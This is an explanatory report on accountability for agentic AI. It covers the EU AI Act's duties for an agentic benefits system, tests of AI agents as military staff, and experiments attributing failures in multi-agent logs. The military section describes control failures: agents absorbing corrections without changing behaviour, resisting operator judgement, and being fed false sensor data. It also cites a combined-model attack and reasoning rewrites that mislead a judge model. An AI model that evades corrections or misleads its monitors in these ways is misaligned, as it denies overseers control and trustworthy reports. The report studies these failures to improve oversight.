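The Act's strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including deciding whether people qualify for essential public benefits and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming those benefits. Robodebt reclaimed benefits, but it used a fixed formula, so the Act would probably not have covered it. The legal definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its output, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) point out that not every automated decision-making system meets that definition.

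According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the Act exempts preparatory work and narrow procedural tasks that do not materially influence a decision, unless they involve profiling. The document agent's summary settled the woman's claim, so the agent does not seem to qualify, even though its work might look preparatory. Enzai, a company that sells AI governance software, reads the draft guidelines as treating an orchestrator and its sub-agents as one high-risk system. This reading seems right, although the guidelines will not be binding even when final.

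The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission, in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, takes the view that the existing definitions cover them, but calls its thinking "only preliminary". Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reported that the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky feared the definition might miss agents' autonomous actions. The benefits system is more clearly covered, because the definition expressly includes systems that generate decisions with varying levels of autonomy.

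The Act's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Date for a benefits system |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Disclosing to people that they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
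| Logs, oversight, the agency's own duties and the rights assessment (Articles 12, 14, 26 and 27) | 2 December 2027 |
| The same four, for a system already in use by then, if its design does not change significantly | 2 August 2030 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | Unclear: August 2026 or December 2027 |

It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet because the EU postponed only part of the Act. The article is in a chapter that already applies, but the right it grants exists only if the system is high-risk, and the EU postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The woman probably could not rely on that right before December 2027.

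Agencies that launch their systems early benefit most from the 2030 deadline. An agency that launched in November 2027 could wait almost three years to comply, as long as it left the design alone. That would give it a reason to keep an old model even when better ones were available.

### Who the provider is

The Act divides its duties between the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it. An agency that assembles its own system is both provider and deployer. It would also certify that system itself, because biometric systems are the only systems listed in Annex III that can need an outside assessment.

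It is less clear who the provider is if the agency buys a general-purpose agent and uses it to decide claims. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. But under the draft guidelines, a supplier that markets an agent for almost any use, without consistently excluding high-risk ones, already has a high-risk system. Who counts as the provider could therefore depend on how the supplier markets the agent. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

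A new provider's duties are harder to meet if the original supplier doesn't help. The 2026 amendments require that supplier to hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and give technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. Companies that supply models or tools for a high-risk system must also agree in writing what information and access they will provide, and can be fined if they don't. Free and open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models are not. US Army investigators, by comparison, can only invite a contractor's employees to testify.

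### What the log has to contain

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to detecting risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system in use, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The Act lists minimum log contents, such as the time of each use and the people who verified the result, only for remote biometric identification. For every other use, it gives no specific guidance on which data to record, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*.

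Processing the woman's claim might take 40 tool calls. A two-line log, recording her application and the refusal, would in a sense record events. A log of every tool call would show that the document agent fetched 11 payslips. To find out where the twelfth month came from, an investigator would also need the message the document agent sent to the eligibility agent.

A bad summary can wrongly deprive someone of a benefit, so Article 12 is best read as requiring the log to include such messages. The agency could do this fairly easily, because the messages are text that the orchestrator already handles.

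Privacy is a bigger obstacle to logging than technology is. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a log contains the data it is meant to protect, which here would include payslips, bank statements and perhaps medical certificates. The agency could log a reference to each document instead of a copy, as long as the case file preserved the version the agent read.

### Changes to the model or its memory

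A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's purpose. The modified system needs a new assessment, and a deployer who makes such a change becomes the provider.

If a supplier replaces the model, whether this counts as a substantial modification depends largely on what the provider planned. An agency that had allowed for new versions, and specified how it would test them, could install one without a new conformity assessment. If it had planned nothing and the new model made more mistakes about income, the change could well be substantial. It is less clear who has modified the system if the supplier updates the model remotely and the agency does nothing. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank report, mentions forthcoming guidelines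 on substantial modification, which may help.

Memory is a harder case because it changes gradually. The eligibility agent might note that one employer's payslips are often wrong. The provider planned for the agent to take notes but didn't plan for that particular note, and one note hardly makes the agent a new system. After a year and several thousand notes, though, the agent might reject evidence it would have accepted at launch.

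*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes taking regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and policies, and reassessing the agent when its behaviour drifts past a set threshold. An agency could do this, and the snapshots would also show an investigator what was in the agent's memory around the date of a disputed decision. The threshold is the weak point because the provider would set it and would have an interest in setting it high.

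### What the official must be able to do

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists five things that the overseer must be able to do:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
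- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- intervene in the system or stop it.

*Agentic process evidence* (2026) stresses that keeping a log is a separate duty. The official who approved the refusal could have overridden it, but had no reason to if the screen showed only a well-written letter and an income of €18,000. To interpret that figure, the official needed to see that it covered 12 months and that there were 11 payslips. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can satisfy the letter of the logging duty and still fail to support oversight. This would be true of a log that listed the payslips and the refusal without connecting them.

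*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that it is naive to assume people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time, or can always halt or reverse its actions. This is a serious problem for agents that act without waiting for approval. The benefits agency can avoid much of it by holding every decision as a draft until an official approves it. It can also pay arrears after a wrongful refusal, though that will not undo an eviction. But officials will not read 40 tool calls for every claim, so they will depend on whatever the interface shows them.

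*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* describes a person approving or rejecting a proposed action, with the decision logged, as exactly the oversight that the Act envisions. That claim is too strong, because approval alone covers only the power to override. More usefully, the paper adds that oversight works only if the system calls on people at the right moments. If the orchestrator referred only doubtful claims to an official, it would probably have let this one through, because nothing about it looked doubtful and the eligibility agent's arithmetic was correct for the summary it received.

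### The agency's own duties

According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), the provider makes oversight possible and the deployer organises it. Under Article 26, the agency, as deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, suspend it if it may present a risk, and report serious incidents. It may not use a system that is missing from the EU's register, and it must tell claimants that it is using the system on their claims. A competent agency can do all of this whether or not the software is an agent.

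However, the Act sets no limit on an overseer's caseload. An official who had to approve 200 drafts in a seven-and-a-half-hour day would have two and a quarter minutes for each. A court might decide that "support" includes enough time, but the article does not mention time.

The agency must keep any logs it controls for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Six months would be far too short for a benefits system. Robodebt ran for more than four years before the government conceded a case, and by then an agency that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted most of the evidence. "Appropriate" should mean at least as long as a claimant can appeal or the agency can reclaim money, though data protection law may require the agency to delete the logs sooner.

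The words "under its control" leave another gap. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* shows that providers have a matching duty under Article 19, but that duty also covers only logs the provider controls. If the agency built the system around a model on a supplier's servers, the agency is the provider, and neither duty would cover records that only the supplier holds. The agency would have to obtain those records by contract or record the same exchanges itself.

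### The fundamental rights assessment

Article 27 requires a public body to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. According to the text on activeMind.legal's *Article 27* page, the assessment covers how the body will use the system, the people affected, the likely harms, the oversight arrangements and the plan if something goes wrong. People write this assessment, so using an agent creates no technical obstacle, but an agent's harms are harder to predict because it chooses its own steps. Staff might have found the error in the example by testing the system on people who had worked for only part of the year, an obvious group to test after Robodebt.

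The 2026 amendments let agencies refer to their data protection assessments instead of repeating them, and require the EU's AI Office to develop a questionnaire. This saves work, though it may also encourage box-ticking. Article 27 does not specifically require legal advice on whether the system's method complies with benefits law, which was the most important document in Robodebt. A country could add that requirement if *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* is right that Article 27 sets only a minimum.

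### The woman's right to an explanation

Article 86 entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision is based on a high-risk system's output, has legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's own view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The agency must provide the explanation, so it cannot simply refer the claimant to its supplier.

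In a good explanation, the agency would tell her that software had collected her payslips, estimated her income at €18,000 by assuming 12 months' work, and drafted a refusal that an official approved. She would see the mistake immediately. The agency could write this from a full log without knowing how the model works internally. It would be a poor explanation to tell her only that software had assisted an official and that her income was too high.

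It is unclear whether the poor version would be lawful. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, asks the EU in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) for guidelines to make explanations meaningful and actionable. An older right under the EU's data protection law may offer a guide. In an opinion quoted by AlgoSoc, Advocate General Pikamäe interpreted that right as covering both the method of calculation and "the reasons for a certain result". If courts read Article 86 the same way, the agency would have to disclose the assumption about the twelfth month.

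Some refusals would be harder to explain. As with the general duty to give reasons, the agency could pass on the agent's stated reason, but any factor the agent left out would stay hidden. Article 86 does not clearly require the agency to find such factors.

A national equality body could look for a pattern across many claims. Under the amended Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation through the authority that supervises AI products. That authority must request the documentation from the agency if necessary.

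### Military and national security uses

None of these duties apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 2(3) excludes these systems, whether a public body or a private company operates them, and the 2026 amendments did not change the exclusion. National security remains the responsibility of the member states under the EU's treaties.

Whether the Act applies depends on how a system is used, not on which product it is. If a defence ministry used the benefits system to decide housing claims from retired soldiers, the Act would probably apply. If it used the same orchestrator to prepare target lists, the Act would not require it to keep a log, assign an overseer or explain anything to the families of those killed. The ministry's obligations would come from the law of war, national law and its own regulations. The Act would also not require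 suppliers to agree what information they will provide, so the ministry would have to secure that in its contracts.

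## AI agents tested as military command staff

Armed forces have long relied on decisions that no superior approved in advance. A platoon leader who loses radio contact still has to act and answer for it afterwards. If people can be accountable for decisions they make alone, a headquarters might be able to let an AI agent make some alone too, depending on what makes the arrangement work among people.

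### Mission command

In what soldiers call mission command, the commander sets the aim and its limits, and subordinates choose the method. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026), an article on wargames at the US Army War College, lists the foundations of mission command as mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative.

Suppose a captain is ordered to hold a bridge until dawn so that her brigade can cross a river. At midnight she learns that the bridge is too weak for tanks and that the brigade will have to use a ford two kilometres away. She cannot reach her superior, so she moves half her company to the ford. She has not followed the order exactly, but she has served its purpose. If she had left the bridge to chase a retreating enemy, she would have replaced her commander's aim with her own.

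Her superior can usually tell the difference by asking what she knew, when she learned it and whether she tried to call. Wilcox and Metcalf ask about harder cases, where a subordinate's initiative in effect sets a new goal or needs reserves that a neighbouring unit is counting on.

This works because the captain and her superior have trained together, so he knows roughly how she reads an order. They share a doctrine in which words like "hold" have a fixed meaning. He can question her before and after she acts. She can also lose her command or face a court martial, which gives her a reason to be careful.

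An agent meets some of these conditions better than others. Doctrine is probably the easiest to meet, since a language model can read every manual the army has published. An agent can also complete far more exercises than any captain, but this helps only if it behaves in the field as it did in the exercises. It will answer questions fluently, though not always faithfully. It cannot be punished, since switching it off may prevent it from repeating a mistake but holds nobody to account.

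The officer who gave the agent its task still has to answer for the result, and so needs a reason to trust the agent. Test results are the obvious substitute for the months an officer would spend working with a human subordinate. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that the US Air Force will need new doctrine, training and permissions before its leaders and operators are comfortable with agents.

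### What tests of an agent can establish

Richard and colleagues examine how much confidence such tests can justify. To argue that a system is fit for use, engineers make a claim about its behaviour, collect test evidence, and explain why it applies to the system in service. For agents, the explanation is the weak part of the argument because the agents can keep changing after the test.

The paper lists seven properties of agents and eight assumptions behind established testing methods. The table pairs each property with the assumption it weakens most directly, though several weaken more than one.

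| Property of agents | Assumption it weakens | Example in a headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent memory | Test results stay valid until someone declares a change to the system | An agent carries its own inferences from one watch to the next |
| Flexible objectives | The aim stays fixed during a task | An agent reorders priorities when intelligence changes |
| Expanding integration | Testers know every connected tool and platform before deployment | An ally's system joins the network |
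| Open-ended actions | Testers can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | An agent invents a new way to reallocate units |
| Proactive information seeking | Testers can specify the inputs | An agent chooses which ships' sensors to query |
| Accumulated randomness | Repeated trials are draws from one stable process | Two staffs with the same problem get different plans |
| Delegation to other agents | Tested parts are a reliable guide to the whole | Supply and strike plans assume different timetables |

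The eighth assumption is that a human operator can supervise the system. Five of the seven properties weaken this assumption. The other two are expanding integration and information seeking.

Richard and colleagues illustrate the problems with short fictional scenes. In one, an agent that allocates forces proposes transferring a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes reassigning the main attack's screening unit an hour before the attack begins, which would leave the attackers exposed. Testers often group similar cases and try one from each group. Because both proposals are unit reassignments, a tester might try only the harmless one and certify both.

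More tests alone would not solve this. Someone first has to write down which reassignments need the commander's approval so that testers can check whether the agent respects that limit. Human staffs often manage without such a list because any experienced officer knows that moving the screening force is a serious matter.

Another scene, titled "Initiative or insubordination", is the captain's case with an agent in her place. The agent coordinates several levels of command and changes priorities without waiting for instructions. It might be responding to new intelligence, as the commander wants, or it might have misread the commander's intent. Its output is the same in either case. Lower headquarters then receive new tasks because of the change, and the commander no longer knows which assumptions the operation is based on.

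Requiring the agent to cite the report behind each change would partly help, because a change with no new report behind it would be suspect. But the agent, like a human subordinate, could cite a genuine report and still have misunderstood what the commander wanted. The commander would have to compare the change with a written statement of intent, so the quality of that statement matters more than it does between people who know each other.

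### Narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that the published methods cannot support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for operational planning". They propose ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support as methods mature.

Three of the claims concern specifiability, or whether testers can describe the system well enough in advance to test it. The first is that the agent is trusted only for a defined role and context. The second is that evaluators can recognise a bad sequence of steps even when the final answer looks acceptable. The third is that software checks the most consequential actions against written rules before the agent carries them out.

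Another three concern stability over time. Operators should be able to distinguish a real change in behaviour from random variation, trace the change to its cause and judge whether it was warranted, and carry a correction through to everything that depends on the mistaken information. The remaining four concern composability, or whether evidence about single agents carries over to a group. Testers would have to re-establish confidence in the assembled system, examine the messages between agents, trace failures to their origin, and detect behaviour that appears only in the group.

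The rule check looks the most useful for accountability. A program checks each action the model outputs before it reaches the tool, and blocks any that lacks the required authorisation. An investigator could then find out which rule was in force and who wrote it. The method works only for limits that someone can state exactly, such as "no reassignment of the screening force without the commander's approval", and not for instructions like "support the main effort", which mission command depends on.

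Evidence about groups of agents is discouraging. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker got unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, although each had complied with fewer than 3 per cent of attacks when targeted alone. The experiment did not involve military headquarters, but it shows that certifying each part of a system is not enough to establish that the whole is safe. They also cite a finding that, for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. A test of the whole system may therefore be too noisy to detect an improvement or a fault.

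A second AI model used to judge the agent's work can be misled by the agent's stated reasoning. In another cited study, researchers rewrote an agent's reasoning without changing its actions, and this raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent.

Because an agent changes while in use, Richard and colleagues suggest giving test evidence an expiry date and assigning the remaining uncertainty to a named owner. Approval to field a system would then be a continuing decision, unlike the pre-deployment reviews in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. An expiry date would take little effort to add, and an investigator would have someone to ask why an agent was still in use based on the previous year's evidence.

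### Measuring control during a mission

In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) aims to measure how well people control an agent while it is working. The paper describes six ways control can fail and gives a measure for each.

| Failure | What happens | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent reads an order differently from what the operator meant | 1 minus the average distance between intended and actual meaning, over a set of test orders |
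| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but hardly changes what it does | Actual change in behaviour divided by intended change |
| Belief resistance | The agent's own evidence outweighs the operator's judgement | The largest gap between the agent's and the operator's confidence in any key assessment |
| Commitment irreversibility | Many small steps add up to something nobody can undo | A running total of irreversibility scores, from 0 to 1 per action, against a limit |
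| State divergence | The operator's idea of what the agent is doing is out of date | Time since the last confirmed briefing |
| Cascade severance | Agents in a group react defensively to one another and stop accepting corrections | The share of agents that respond correctly and follow their last orders |

The governance software would convert each measure to a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is full control. The overall control quality score is the lowest of the six:

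CQS = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)

Because the score is the minimum, an agent that communicates well but ignores corrections still scores low. Below 0.6, the agent may take only reversible actions. Below 0.4, it needs explicit authorisation for each action, and below 0.2, it goes into a predefined safe state, such as returning to base. The software enforces these limits by removing tools from the agent, so it cannot reason its way around them.

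Sahoo works through a hypothetical mission in which eight drones monitor a river crossing. The score starts at 0.92. After 23 minutes an adversary feeds in false sensor data, three drones accept it, and the score drops to 0.64. The commander tells all the drones to disregard the supposed target. One of them acknowledges the order but makes only 40 per cent of the intended change. The score falls to 0.58, and all eight drones can no longer take irreversible actions. The commander then resets that drone's belief state, and by minute 45 the score has risen to 0.86.

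Nobody appears to have tried any of this. The paper reports no trial, the figures in the scenario are illustrative, and Sahoo says the measures still need empirical calibration.

The scenario also appears to use inconsistent targets for the second measure, which divides the correction ratio by a target. At the start, a ratio of 0.92 gives a score of 0.92, which implies a target of 1. Five minutes after the false data arrives, a ratio of 0.4 gives a score of 0.67, which implies a target of 0.6. If the target had stayed at 1, the overall score at that moment would have been 0.40, on the boundary of the next level of restriction. The error is small, but it shows how much the level of restriction would depend on settings that nobody has yet justified.

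Some of the measures would be easy to compute, such as the time since the last briefing. Others require inputs that a busy headquarters may not have. To measure belief resistance, the operator must state a confidence level for every key assessment and keep it current. The interpretive score requires a numerical distance between two meanings and a panel's written record of what each order was supposed to mean. A panel could write this before deployment, but it is hard to see who would do so during the mission, when the score is supposed to be updated in real time.

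A more serious problem is that the irreversibility budget alone would let an armed drone transmit five weapons releases before it had to pause. Sahoo gives a weapons release the maximum score of 1, and each drone in the scenario has a budget of 5. A budget suits small commitments that accumulate, so a single grave action needs its own rule.

Even a rough version could help an investigator, because the commander sets the budget and has to authorise any increase. The investigator could use the log to see who let the agent continue and what the dashboard displayed at the time. If command responsibility were in question, an officer who had carried on with a score of 0.3 would have trouble claiming ignorance.

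### When approval becomes a rubber stamp

Measuring the agent reveals little about the person supervising it. Richard and colleagues leave methods for testing supervision to later work, but they describe the difficulty in one scene, where an agent continuously proposes new tasks for units as their condition changes. The faster the agent produces proposals, the more each officer has to review, and officers have the least time for each one when the fighting is most intense.

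The approval rate would rise if the agent's proposals got better or if the officers stopped reading them. Because a log showing 99 per cent approval could reflect either, Richard and colleagues want headquarters to record rejections and the reasons for them.

Approval is informed if the officer had the information, time and skill to recognise a bad proposal and was free to reject it. It is nominal if the officer would have approved a bad proposal as well, although the log entry is the same in both cases.

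Older research on automation gives reason to expect that human approval will gradually become nominal. In studies that Richard and colleagues review, more automation improves routine performance but makes people slower to notice failures and worse at recovering from them. When people have to take over from a remote system, the time available often predicts success better than their experience does. Recent studies found that people overseeing software and web agents check selectively and rely on rules of thumb, because they cannot inspect everything the agents do.

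### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has published the most figures on AI as a planning aid. In 2025 it ran three trials called DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In the first, American and Canadian personnel worked with software developers for two weeks, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. The Air Force said that AI made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

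In the second trial, seven development teams, six of them from industry, had two weeks to build tools that match weapons to targets. Henley reports in the Air Force release *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the tools produced recommendations in under ten seconds, with accuracy "on par with human performance". Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

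Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team that ran the trials, was less enthusiastic. He said the AI took about eight seconds to produce ten courses of action, while people took 16 minutes to produce three, but that not all of the AI's options were viable. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the errors were subtle. Claude told The War Zone, in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that a tool might, for example, pick a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud.

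The release and the general can both be right, because the human plans may have had as many faults as the AI plans, though the faults would be different. An experienced planner probably would not forget the weather, so an officer reviewing a plan might not think to check whether it accounts for the weather.

At 6,000 solutions an hour, a single officer would have 0.6 seconds to review each, so software would rank them and show the officer the few it ranked highest. The officer could consider those properly and might give informed approval, but no one would have looked at the thousands of others the software rejected.

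The third trial, under way in September 2025, required complete courses of action, such as how to get a bomber to its target with refuelling and air-defence suppression. American, Canadian and British operators took part. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the tools needed less than a minute and that 97 per cent of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their options met that standard. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted these results with the subtle errors in other recent Air Force tests.

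The result is impressive, but it compares the best of the tools with typical human performance. The organisers also added weather by hand, through events such as airfield closures, because the simulation could not fully include it. Weather was Claude's example of what the second trial's tools had missed, so the 97 per cent is weak evidence that developers had fixed the problem.

It is unclear whether operators in these trials gave informed approval. Evaluators could evidently recognise bad options, since they counted them. One operator, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point, which suggests she read them critically. But the Air Force's accounts contain no figures on how often operators rejected an option, how long they spent on each or how many flawed ones they accepted. The tools were also built for single planning tasks.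 They did not command sub-agents or carry memory through a campaign, so the trials did not test most of the properties Richard and colleagues list.

If the figures hold up, an officer who accepted everything from the best tool would have a viable plan 97 per cent of the time, while one who planned without it would have a viable plan about half the time. The officer who planned without the tool could explain a bad plan much better, but a commander trying to win a battle would reasonably prefer the tool. Accountability would then depend on whether anyone could explain the 3 per cent of plans that were not viable.

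The Air Force has continued the work. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reported faster decisions in a related battle-management experiment in July, and *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reported on another DASH trial in September.

### "The machine said it was okay"

The Army War College's evidence comes from observation of two exercises in July 2025. Both used Donovan, a system from the company Scale AI that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and at least one used it on a classified network.

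On 18 July, officers on a staff course played a wargame set in the Pacific. The instructors had discouraged one team from using Donovan at the start, and the team turned to it as soon as they were allowed. Donovan recommended a plan that looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players realised this after 30 minutes. One of them still defended the plan, saying "The machine said it was okay". Wilcox and Metcalf believe the delay nearly cost the team the game.

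This is a fairly clear case of nominal approval that later became informed. The team accepted the plan without checking whether they had the resources for it, though they could have. They found the fault themselves, but only after half an hour of play, by which time units in a real operation might already have been moving.

In the other exercise, on 1 July, Army strategists in training drafted a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. The students showed they were willing to overrule Donovan by settling on a less aggressive policy than it had first recommended. But neither they nor Donovan considered Taiwan, and the human facilitator had to point this out. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI, by design, cannot arrive at a consideration that nobody has given it.

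One exercise cannot support that conclusion. The students also missed Taiwan, which does not show that students are incapable of such reasoning. GPT-4o was more than a year old at the time, and much stronger models have been released since. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential" and acknowledge that the technology has already advanced. Their larger worry is that agents will displace human judgement.

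The omission still illustrates why a missing consideration is harder to catch than a bad recommendation, which an officer can see and reject. The students knew what Donovan had proposed when they approved it, but not what it had left out. A staff guards against this by having people with different backgrounds review the same plan, and the facilitator provided that check here.

AI may reduce the number of people who do targeting work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a finding that 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The smaller staff saves labor, but it also leaves fewer people who might object and fewer witnesses for an investigator to interview.

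### How readily people follow bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability warrants. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested it on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used features such as tail shape to identify pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile. They completed five practice rounds and then ten real ones, with 7 or 10 seconds for each identification.

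After most answers, participants received a suggestion from what they were told was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They were also told that the adviser had either been extensively tested or was still being tested. The researchers randomised whether the suggestion was right. Participants could then keep their answer or change it.

People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. They switched in 25 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of overconfidence, in which people who know a little about AI trust it most. Giving officers a one-day introduction to AI might therefore make the problem worse, though the study compared different people and did not follow anyone through training.

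Switching can be reasonable, because someone who is barely better than chance has good reason to listen to an adviser. Participants got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, and guessing would give 2.5.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the civilians. The rates were 14 and 23 per cent in the paper's tables, but 6.5 and 11.6 per cent in its text. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human or AI. Officers should behave this way, giving weight to evidence of reliability and not to who or what gives the advice.

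In the easier rounds, the civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9 per cent of trials. That percentage appears to include trials in which the advice was right, so the share among people who received wrong advice would be higher. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and suggest that military education may be the reason.

Skill at the task is an equally good explanation. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the civilians, and Horowitz and Kahn had already found that people who did better in practice switched less. If skill is the explanation, courses about AI will help less than keeping officers good at the work the AI now does for them, which will be difficult if they seldom do that work themselves.

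In the easier rounds, participants could see all the features needed for a correct answer, so they could check the advice and give informed approval. In some of the harder rounds, one feature was completely hidden, so even a conscientious participant could accept the advice only on trust. An officer who sees a target's coordinates and a confidence score, but not the underlying image, is in the same position.

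Accidents have happened both when people relied too much on automated systems and when they rejected correct information from them. Horowitz and Kahn describe two incidents in 2003 in which three people died partly because Patriot missile systems made errors and crews habitually left them on automatic settings. Kahn and colleagues write that in 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew rejected the ship's combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian. A high rate of rejecting a system's output therefore does not prove that people are supervising it well.

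Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. If that holds for planning, officers would find it harder to supervise a tool that is right 97 per cent of the time than one that is right 70 per cent of the time, because they would rarely find anything wrong.

Sahoo proposes testing agents in service with small, harmless corrections that the agents cannot distinguish from real orders. During exercises, a headquarters could test its officers in a similar way by planting flawed plans among an agent's proposals and counting how many the officers catch at different speeds. An investigator who found only a logged approval for a real strike could then at least look up how often officers working at that pace had noticed a flawed plan.

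## Experiments on reconstructing what agents did and why

A logged approval shows that an officer accepted a plan, but not where a flaw in the plan came from. To trace the flaw, an investigator has to work backwards through the agents' log, much as Hickman's team worked through the Kunduz recordings and interviews. Researchers have tested parts of this work on agents, mostly with web-research questions and software tasks. Their results give a rough idea of how much an investigator could establish.

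### Finding the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test of failure attribution. The test uses 184 logs in which a team of agents failed to answer a question. Automatically assembled teams produced 126 of the logs, which had at most ten steps each. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built system with five agents, and had up to 130 steps.

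The aim is to find the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the team succeed. In a failed run, agent i's action at step t qualifies if replacing it with a correct one, and letting the later steps follow from that change, would make the run succeed.

Three experts read the logs and judged what would have happened if the mistake had been corrected. Nobody reran the tasks to check. The work took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log, partly because the experts had to visit the websites an agent had used to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. They were unsure of between 15 and 30 per cent of their labels and settled those by discussion, so the answers this test treats as correct are partly a matter of opinion.

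Zhang and colleagues then had a language model, GPT-4o, search the logs in three ways. The figures below are averages that give equal weight to the short and long logs, and they cover runs with and without access to the correct answer to the question.

| Method | How the model reads the log | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | Reads everything, then names an agent and a step | 53.5% | 8.7% |
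| Step by step | Reads forward and stops at the first step it judges mistaken | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | Picks the half that contains the mistake, then halves again | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Reading everything worked best for finding the agent but was worse than guessing for finding the step, probably because judging an agent requires the whole log, while a model easily misses a single detail in a long text. On the longest logs, all three methods almost never found the exact step. Reading everything came within five steps of the correct one on 43 per cent of the Magentic-One logs, which may be close enough for a person who will read that part of the log anyway.

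The methods did better across many failures than on single ones. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent cause of Magentic-One's failures. That result could help an auditor decide which part of a system to fix, but it is little help to a claimant or a bereaved family asking about one decision.

### Results in 2026

Accuracy has since improved a great deal. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identified the right agent in 72.3 per cent of the 184 logs and the exact step in 52.7 per cent, apparently the best published result on the full set. The software first works out which earlier steps each step drew information from. It then looks for steps that may violate the task's requirements, traces their effects on later steps, and picks the error whose correction would have made the run succeed.

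In one log, the agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two rankings. A web agent retrieved a table at step 12, an assistant compared the rankings at step 16, and the team answered five at step 19, when the correct answer was six. The table listed *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the assistant left it out and included the film below it. The software traced the wrong answer back from step 19 and identified step 16 as the source of the error, as the human experts had.

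Better methods account for part of the improvement. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Liao, Zhai and colleagues used GPT-4o, as the 2025 experiment had, but also traced how errors spread. They found the exact step in 50.0 per cent of the short logs and 32.8 per cent of the long ones. The best of the 2025 methods, without access to the correct answers, had found it in 16.6 and 8.8 per cent.

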